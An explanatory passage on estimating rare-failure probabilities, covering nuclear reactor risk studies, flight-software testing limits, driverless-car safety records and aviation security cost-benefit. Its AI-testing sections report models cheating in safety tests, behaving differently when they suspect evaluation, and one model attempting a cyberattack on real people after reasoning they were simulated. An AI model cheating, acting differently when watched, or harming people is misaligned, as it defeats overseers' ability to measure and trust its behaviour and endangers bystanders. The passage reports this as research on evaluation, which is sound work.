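Now suppose that one in ten of a generator's failures has a cause that disables every generator on the site, such as a flood or contaminated fuel. Of the 0.02, a shared cause accounts for 0.002 and the generator's own faults for 0.018:

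Both generators fail = 0.002 + (0.018 × 0.018) = 0.0023

The shared cause makes core damage almost six times as likely. It also makes a third generator nearly worthless:

| | Two generators | Three generators |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1 in 500,000 years | 1 in 25 million years |
| One failure in ten disables every generator | 1 in 86,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |

The third generator makes the plant 50 times safer if failures are independent, but with the common cause it reduces the risk by only about 14%. A pump driven by the reactor's own steam would help more, since bad diesel fuel couldn't stop it. Clifford Beck of the AEC made the same point to General Electric in the 1960s, when he argued that lines of defence should differ in kind.

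The Fukushima site in Japan failed in this way when the tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of its 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

### The Farmer curve

Trees produce a probability for each accident, but regulators also need to know how low that probability should be. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer, who thought the choice of design-basis accidents was arbitrary, proposed a limit that covered accidents of every size. He plotted the probability of a release against the amount of radioactive iodine released, and drew a line marking the largest release he would accept at each probability. A reactor was acceptable if all its accidents fell below the line.

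If the line had followed expected loss, an accident ten times as large would have had to be ten times as rare. Farmer believed that people minded one large accident more than many small ones with the same total harm, so he bent the line so that the largest releases had to be even rarer. Kaplan and Garrick made a related objection to multiplying probability by consequence. Farmer's curve was a standard that used both probability and consequence, but engineers couldn't apply it with confidence until they could calculate the probabilities.

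### The Reactor Safety Study

By 1972 the AEC was under pressure to produce those probabilities. Opponents of nuclear power quoted WASH-740 against it, a senator was asking for the unpublished update, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence for the claim that the worst accidents were too unlikely to consider. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. The study cost several million dollars and eventually employed nearly 60 experts, who combined the two kinds of tree into one method, now known as probabilistic risk assessment.

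The commissioners expected good news, and in May 1973, before he had done much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen told them that a core-melt accident with serious health effects had a probability of about 1 in a million. The draft released in August 1974 put the overall probability of an accident at 1 in 17,000, far higher than most people in the field had assumed. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) quote the published version as giving a probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year for a core melt, or 1 in 200 a year for a country with 100 reactors. The study found that most accidents would have minor consequences, and that the main dangers were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures rather than the huge pipe breaks and ruptured vessels that designers had concentrated on.

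Critics attacked the study as soon as it came out for gaps in the data, mistakes in the calculations and too little outside review. They objected most to the summary, which compared the estimated risk of reactors with risks like that of air travel. The risk of air travel can be calculated from a long record of crashes, while Rasmussen's figures were very uncertain. An AEC commissioner who hoped to reassure the public had added the comparison. After a critical review by an outside committee, the NRC announced in early 1979 that it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable.

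That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and turned down the emergency cooling. A small leak made worse by human error was the kind of accident the study had warned about. The NRC soon began to use the study's findings in its regulations.

The accident supported the study's account of what could go wrong, but one event is little evidence of whether 1 in 20,000 was right. American reactors of the common water-cooled type had run for about 3,840 reactor-years by the mid-2010s, with one core-damage accident. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of such accidents is 0.19, and the chance of at least one is about 17%. The record is therefore consistent with the estimate, but also with a rate several times higher.

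### What core damage frequency leaves out

The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* describes the three stages that a modern risk assessment of a nuclear plant can include. Level 1 calculates how often the core will be damaged. Level 2 follows the accident inside the plant and estimates how much radioactive material escapes, and when. Level 3, the only stage that measures the risk to the public, takes into account the weather, the surrounding population and the evacuation to estimate deaths, illness and economic loss.

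Under the NRC's official safety goals, adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add less than a thousandth to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident, and less than a thousandth to their existing risk of dying from cancer. Testing a plant against these goals directly requires a Level 3 study, which is expensive and has the largest uncertainties of the three levels, partly because its results depend so much on the wind. In practice, NRC staff compare Level 1 and some Level 2 results with substitute limits. The best-known is a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

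"Core damage" covers a wide range of outcomes. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, define it as damage to the fuel that could significantly affect public health if the radioactive material escaped, whether or not any does. Three Mile Island, where the containment held in most of the radioactive material, counts as one core-damage accident, and so does Chernobyl, where an explosion scattered it across Europe. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* describes an analysis of past nuclear events in which Fukushima did more damage than all the others combined. When one event dominates the total to this extent, the number of accidents is almost no guide to the total damage.

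A core damage frequency gives the chance of an accident but not its consequences, which may range from no harm to the public to the evacuation of a region. This is the opposite of the problem in 1957, when the consequences of the worst accident were known but not its probability.

### The Level 3 project

In 2011 the NRC told its staff to do a new Level 3 study, the first it had sponsored since 1990. The staff examined one anonymous site with two nearly identical reactors, including the pools that hold used fuel and the dry casks that store older fuel. They published 21 draft reports over several years, and the NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026) announced the last one, a draft summary, in May 2026.

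*NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives both the frequency of radioactive releases and the expected economic cost within 50 miles, in 2015 dollars. The last column shows the average cost of one release, which is the expected cost divided by the frequency.

| Source of the release | Frequency | Expected cost per year | Average cost of one release |
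|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor while running, all causes | 1 in 6,300 years | $230,000 | $1.4 billion |
| One reactor while shut down, faults inside the plant only | 1 in 21,000 years | $150,000 | $3.2 billion |
| Both reactors, one class of severe earthquake | 1 in 400,000 years | $9,630 | $3.9 billion |
| Used-fuel pools, all causes | 1 in 1.7 million years | $8,400 | $14 billion |
| Both reactors and the pools, same class of earthquake | 1 in 32 million years | $589 | $19 billion |

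In this table, the rarer releases are also more expensive. A release from the fuel pools is nearly 300 times less likely than one from a running reactor but costs about ten times as much. Core damage frequency doesn't cover the pools, because their fuel is no longer in a reactor core. Even so, the running reactor has the largest expected cost, so the usual focus on reactors seems justified at this site.

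The results for health are more reassuring than the core damage frequency. For someone living within 10 miles, the yearly chance of dying of cancer because of an accident at one running reactor is about 1 in 16 million. Around 2 in 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so the NRC's goal of a thousandth of the existing risk is about 2 in a million. The plant's risk is about 30 times lower than that. However, its core damage frequency is about 1 in 8,000 per year, slightly worse than the substitute limit of 1 in 10,000.

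The timing of an accident helps explain the difference. In the severe earthquake that Cooper and colleagues studied most closely, the evacuation is over after about 12½ hours, and radioactive iodine begins to leave the reactors between 18 and 158 hours after the earthquake. Most people would have left by then, but they could still lose their homes and land, a loss that the NRC's health goals don't count.

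These figures are approximate and describe the plant as it was in 2012, before it received the portable pumps and generators that American plants bought after Fukushima. Anderson (2026), writing for the industry's trade association in *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report*, says this equipment has roughly halved core damage frequency. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in their draft *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, estimated the frequency of releases from a shut-down reactor at about a quarter of the figure in the 2026 paper. The project also gives a higher frequency for releases from a running reactor (1 in 6,300) than for core damage (1 in 8,000), although releases should be rarer.

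Anderson argues that the project gives no reason to require Level 3 studies of existing plants, since it found large safety margins and such studies are complicated and costly. That is a fair reading of the results for this one site, but the number of people downwind, which Level 3 studies are meant to account for, varies a great deal from plant to plant.

### Accidents at two reactors at once

Most earlier assessments covered one reactor at a time, but three reactors melted down at Fukushima. The Level 3 project therefore also estimated how often both reactors at its site would suffer core damage together. If accidents at the two were independent, the chance of both in the same year would be 1 in 8,000 multiplied by itself, or 1 in 64 million. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) estimates the chance at about 1 in 77,000, more than 800 times higher.

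The NRC's team got this figure by taking the accident sequences already worked out for one reactor and estimating how likely the same cause was to disable the other. They had little data on this, so they used deliberately high standard values. They assumed that a common-cause failure at one reactor had a 20% chance of affecting its twin for most types of equipment, and a 100% chance for most earthquake damage.

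Earthquakes account for 53% of the estimated double accidents, and loss of the cooling water supply accounts for another 25%. In the strongest earthquakes, 90% to 100% of the accidents that damage one core also damage the other. Across all causes, the share is only about 10%, because the two reactors have little equipment in common. It could be much higher at a site where the reactors share more equipment. The team also warns that its method may become impractical for more than two reactors, because the number of combinations grows so fast.

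### Predicted and observed accident rates

Reactors have now run long enough to compare the calculated frequencies with what happened. Rose and Sweeting count four core-melt accidents at power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or about one per 3,700 reactor-years. They treat Fukushima as one accident because a single tsunami caused it. With only four accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 1,442 to one per 13,548 reactor-years (95% confidence interval).

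Raju's comparison is harsher. He counts eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, or about 1 per 1,900 reactor-years, with Fukushima as three because three reactors contributed to the operating time. Companies offering new reactors to India had claimed rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year. At the lowest claimed rate, the expected number of accidents in that time is 0.0015. Raju also applies Bayes' theorem, initially treating every possible rate as equally likely. Even if Fukushima counts only once, he finds that the probability that the true rate was 1 in 10 million or less is 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

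The industry made those claims about new designs, though, and the accidents happened in older ones. Raju repeats the analysis assuming that reactors have become steadily and rapidly safer, and still finds the claims almost impossible to reconcile with the record. But a steady trend may not capture a new design that removes a whole class of accidents. His result therefore shows that reactors in general have been less safe than vendors say their new designs are, but it does not establish that the vendors are wrong.

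Estimates for reactors that are already running are a fairer comparison with the record. Siu and colleagues at the NRC collected recent assessments of 61 American reactors. The core damage frequencies ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000, with an average of 1 in 20,000, the same as in the Reactor Safety Study. If that average had applied to every reactor in the world, the expected number of accidents in Rose and Sweeting's period would have been 0.74, and the chance of four or more would have been under 1%.

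Siu and colleagues object that this treats all reactors as interchangeable. Estimates for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and designs, sites and regulators vary even more across the world. Chernobyl's design, for example, was never used in the United States. World averages also ignore the changes that operators made after each accident. For these reasons, the NRC doesn't base its decisions on world averages. Siu and colleagues accept, however, that a large gap between the accident record and the calculations should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

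There is some evidence that reactors have become safer. Rose and Sweeting found that the rate of events in a longer list of lesser accidents and incidents fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. If core melts became rarer at the same pace, this would explain less than half of the gap between 1 in 3,700 and 1 in 20,000. The rest could come from differences between countries, accidents that the models miss, or bad luck, and four accidents are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

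Operating experience is also too limited to check the probabilities calculated for new reactors. Westinghouse estimates the core damage frequency of its AP1000 at about 1 in 2 million per reactor-year, but reactors worldwide had accumulated only about 15,000 reactor-years by 2012. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) recommend checking such calculations against near misses, which happen often enough for their frequency to be measured.

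## Flight-control software: how far failure-free testing can bound a probability

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer reads the pilot's commands and moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A bad enough software failure could kill everyone on board, so the consequences are clear. The usual target for the probability is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

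Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why it is sensible to require such a low rate. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the flight-control computer is only one of many critical systems. At the time, the Federal Aviation Administration's version of the target left out software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable because a target based on the risk to the whole aircraft has to cover every cause of failure.

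Reactor engineers' fault trees are little help here, because software fails through design mistakes, and nobody has a table of failure rates for those. The obvious alternative is to run the software for a long time and see whether it fails.

### The rule of three

Software doesn't wear out, and a program in a given state always responds to the same input in the same way. It can still have a failure probability, as Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Its inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world, so nobody can tell when it will receive one that it handles wrongly.

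Suppose a program fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure probability at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. After 300 such trials the bound is about 1%, because a program with a higher failure probability would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

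If each flight hour counts as a trial, an upper bound of one failure per billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Running ten copies day and night for a year is more realistic and gives about 88,000 hours. If none of them fails, the upper bound is one failure per 29,000 hours, which is about 34,000 times too high.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used a stricter target of a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over a whole ten-hour flight. They calculated that a system that just met this target would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

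Speeding up the tests helps only if the system handles inputs slowly in normal use. If a program handled one input a day and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing would shrink to about 16 months. But a flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate would save no time. Someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

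### Debugging and backup programs

Programmers fix bugs as they find them, so the failure rate should fall during testing. In principle, they could extend this trend to predict when the program will be reliable enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed the first bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. To meet the ten-hour target, it would have to fail on no more than about 1 in 360 trillion inputs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

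Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug, which programmers can rule out only with more testing.

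Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each version gives a wrong answer to one input in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same input is about 3 in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 93 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour.

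In practice, the versions don't fail independently. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every team, much as contaminated fuel can stop every diesel generator at a reactor. Separate versions still improve reliability, but nobody can show by testing that they improve it enough. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal a joint failure.

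### What a clean record says about the future

The rule of three does not give the probability that a program will work tomorrow. That requires Bayes' theorem, and therefore a starting belief about the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who knows nothing, which in their calculation amounts to treating every rate as equally likely. A clean record of t₀ hours makes high rates less credible. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives:

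Chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability of no failure is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of failing during a ten-hour flight is about 1 in 100, while the target of one failure per billion hours corresponds to 1 in 100 million. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, the program would first need to have run for a billion hours without failure.

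An observer who already has good reason to trust the program will conclude that failure is less likely, but most of that confidence comes from the initial trust, not the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only 1,000 hours. They essentially have to believe it has that chance before the test begins.

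Such a belief could come from the developer's track record. If all ten earlier projects using the same methods succeeded, an observer who started with no opinion should put the next one's chance of success at 11 in 12. But "success" means that each earlier product was ultra-reliable, and developers rarely have evidence of that. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong about the real world.

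Some complex products have proved extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But that evidence came from many switches already in service.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few engineers could justify a starting probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend, and the analyst finds the least favourable answer consistent with those beliefs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the view that expert judgement will remain part of safety arguments because so much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

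Suppose engineers are 90% confident that an emergency shutdown program fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and can say nothing else about it. In the worst case, they would give the other 10% to the program always failing, so the chance of failure at the next demand would be about 10%. 1,000 tests without a failure rule that case out. The worst remaining case is that the 10% falls on a failure rate of about 1 in 900 demands, which is dangerous but could have gone unnoticed in the tests. The chance of failure at the next demand is now at most about 1 in 7,200. An observer who started with no opinion would put it at about 1 in 1,000.

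More testing can't push this worst case below 1 in 10,000, because the engineers' stated belief allows the failure probability to be exactly that. A stronger conclusion needs stronger prior evidence. For example, engineers who are 90% sure that a flight-control program contains no dangerous bugs can expect at least a 90% chance of no failure over the life of the fleet. Even without testing, that matches the billion-hour target for 1,000 aircraft, provided their 90% confidence is justified.

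The method can also allow for doubt about whether the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, applied it to a nuclear plant's protection system and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If the tests resemble one another, a program with an unacceptable failure rate may still pass them all. Their *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a lengthening run of failure-free tests can eventually reduce confidence in the software. One possible explanation is that a very long run of successes may suggest that the tests are repetitive.

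Salako and Muhammad (2025) continue research on the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, deriving worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure.

### Certification without a number

A 1992 draft of the avionics software standard, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, sets no numerical limit on software errors because no trusted way was found to estimate the probability of remaining errors. It instead sets out good practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. IEC 61508, a more general safety standard, recommends statistical testing for software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

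Engineers can also design systems that don't depend on near-perfect software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, analysts could never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free tests support that figure, and running that many is feasible. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection. This approach is harder in an aircraft that cannot fly without its computer, although fly-by-wire can prevent some accidents by guarding against pilot error.

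### Driverless cars

In 2016 the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no more deadly, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years. This is still much easier to demonstrate than the aviation target, because human drivers cause deaths about 270 times as often per hour as that target allows catastrophic failures.

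Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has now almost reached RAND's figure. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. However, the record includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him.

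With one death instead of none, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7. If this was the only death, the upper bound is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still above the human rate in RAND's calculation. Waymo would need about 435 million miles to bring the bound below that rate. One could argue against counting a crash in which another vehicle ran into the Waymo, but RAND's human rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

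Less severe crashes are common enough to give a clearer answer. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 where it would have expected 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own study of about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, though, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

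This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people in the places where they drive. It is less certain that they also kill fewer people, because the ratio of deaths to injuries may differ between computer and human drivers. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the company's comparison excludes motorways and covers cities with almost no snow. The miles also go back to 2019, so some were driven by older software. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mostly shows the value of automatic braking. The IIHS's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

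### A thousand clean runs of an AI model

AI developers test a model by giving it tasks and counting how often it does something it shouldn't. If it completes 1,000 runs without a particular failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% per run. That bound may be low enough for a minor fault. But if people use the model a million times a day, the result is consistent with up to 3,000 failures a day.

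Testing works well for common failures because they occur often enough to count. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The worst model had 67 violations, so its true rate could be roughly 11% to 18%, allowing only for chance. The rule of three is needed for rarer failures, including any that would be catastrophic.

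The 0.3% bound also assumes that the 1,000 runs are independent. Suppose developers produced them by slightly varying 20 basic scenarios, and the model's success depends almost entirely on which basic scenario is used. The runs are then closer to 20 independent tests than 1,000, and the upper bound is about 14%.

The tests must also resemble real use. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to ensure this by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having a new model write the next reply (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after the release of GPT-5.4. Most forecasts, for this and earlier models, were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most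 of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model.

In the same study, 11 of the 20 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next, so a failure-free test record may not carry over to the next model. Aircraft makers can keep a certified program unchanged, but AI developers replace their models every few months. Each new model needs its own tests, or a good argument that the earlier results still apply.

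### When models suspect a test

Flight software does not usually respond to signs that it is in a test, but AI models often notice them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers its tests of new models before release. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

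A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave normally. But suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 failure-free runs, and behaves differently when it suspects nothing. Then only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If researchers can identify those runs, the upper bound on its probability of failure in that state is about 7%, instead of 0.3%.

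The difference can make a model look worse in tests than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings while carrying out a task, both in a safety test and in comparable situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test. The models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, against 5% to 24% of real cases.

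Success depended most on the purpose the models inferred for the test. They succeeded in 61% of the runs in which they inferred it correctly, but in only 23% of those in which they inferred that the aim was to resist malicious instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen then told the models only that they were being evaluated, it made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test situations matched real ones only approximately, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

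In a small experiment, another model differed in the more worrying direction, cheating less when told that it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by mentioning that the task was part of a benchmark. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. If the result is typical, a test that the model recognises could understate its cheating almost fivefold.

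To correct for test awareness, developers would therefore have to measure its effect for each model and type of test; they cannot just add a fixed safety margin. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2 without estimating how much the model's behaviour changed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic itself concedes in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

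Models can also reason that they may be in a test when the people affected are real. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. They recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

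More realistic tests reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues built tests from real conversations, models suspected a test about as rarely as in real use. But OpenAI warns that a model can still recognise such a simulation if its simulated tools give inconsistent replies, and that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

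## Air marshals and cockpit barriers: solving for the probability that would justify the cost

Economists can put a rough price on the damage from flying a hijacked airliner into a building, because it happened on 11 September 2001. The yearly chance of another attempt is much harder to estimate, because it depends on people who choose when and where to attack and who may change their plans when security changes.

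Mark Stewart, an Australian specialist in infrastructure reliability, and John Mueller, an American political scientist, worked out how likely an attack would have to be for a security measure to be worth its cost. They left officials to judge whether the real probability is higher or lower.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The US Department of Homeland Security divides the risk of terrorism into three parts. Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

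Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

This is an expected loss with the probability split in two. Engineers use the same formula for floods, where the threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the damage behind the levee. Unlike a river, terrorists can respond to stronger defenses by attacking somewhere else. They may look for targets that are easy to hit and where an attack would do a lot of damage, so the threat depends on the other two terms.

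Suppose two airports each face a 10% chance of an attack every year. Half of all attacks would succeed, and a success would cost $10 billion. Each airport then has an expected loss of $0.5 billion a year, or $1 billion for both. New security at one airport cuts the chance of success there from 50% to 10%. The new total depends on how the attackers respond:

- They ignore the change: $0.1 billion + $0.5 billion = $0.6 billion a year
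- They all switch to the other airport: 0.2 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $1 billion a year
- Those who would have attacked the protected airport give up: $0.5 billion a year

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) makes the general point that analysts overstate the benefit of a defence if they ignore attackers' ability to switch targets, and understate it if they ignore deterrence.

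Attackers can respond to the risk analysis itself. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. If the attackers learn the ranking and avoid the attack ranked first, they make the ranking wrong. If they are unsure what will work and choose that attack because the experts ranked it first, they make the ranking right, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

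Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B looks like the obvious choice for an attacker, so the defender might put everything into stopping it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and falls back on A if it won't:

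- Protecting only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average
- Protecting against both saves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000 lives

If the attacker couldn't do this research, protecting only against B would be better. The right defence therefore depends on what the attacker will know, which the defender usually has to guess. Brown and Cox recommend considering every attack probability consistent with the evidence and choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. This is a milder version of the maximin rule behind dam design. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) favours models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence. Researchers who model AI-assisted attacks also have to allow for attackers who adapt.

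### The 2010 review

Congress asked the National Research Council to examine how the Department of Homeland Security analysed risk. The council's committee studied six of the department's models and processes. It judged the models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, because they used extensive data and analysts had checked them against real events. It found none of the department's other methods yet adequate for supporting decisions, because their validity and reliability were untested.

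The committee objected to multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence as if they were independent, though not to thinking about terrorism in those terms. It also found that some models gave falsely precise results, and that one for biological attacks needed far more estimates than experts had the knowledge to supply. Officials in some grant programmes had already cut the weight given to threat from 0.20 to 0.10 so that their rankings would depend less on assumptions about it.

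The committee urged the department to explore game theory, which models each side's best response to the other. But it conceded that fully game-theoretic methods were not yet ready for realistically complex problems. In the meantime, officials had to decide how much to spend on air marshals.

### Deriving the break-even probability

A security measure is worth its cost if the losses it prevents are larger than what it costs. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013), the yearly net benefit is:

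Net benefit = p × L × r − C

Here p is the yearly probability of an attack that would succeed without any security, L is the loss from such an attack, r is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C is its yearly cost. Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p = C ÷ (L × r)

Suppose a measure costs $1 million a year and removes 10% of the risk of a $1 billion attack. It breaks even if the annual chance of an attack is 1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1), or 1%. A result above 1 is the number of attacks per year needed to break even rather than a probability. The same formula works for any costly precaution, including spending on AI safety.

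With the formula, the analyst doesn't have to estimate the probability of an attack but still has to estimate r, which has to account for any effect of the measure on attackers' choices.

### Barriers, armed pilots and marshals

Since 2003, airliners in the US have had reinforced cockpit doors, but pilots sometimes open them to use the toilet or collect a meal. According to a study by the aviation standards body RTCA, trained hijackers could conceivably take the cockpit within seconds at such a moment. A secondary barrier is a light, folding gate that the crew close across the aisle before opening the door. Some pilots also volunteer to carry guns to protect the cockpit, and armed federal air marshals travel on a small share of flights.

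To estimate r, Stewart and Mueller first asked how many hijackings the other defences would stop. They assumed that each of 11 layers of security before boarding, such as intelligence work and passenger screening, had a 10% chance of stopping the plot. On the aircraft, they gave passengers a 5% chance, the crew 10%, any other police officer on board 1% and the reinforced door 75%. If the layers work independently, the share of hijackings that get past all of them is:

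0.9¹¹ × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.066, or 6.6%

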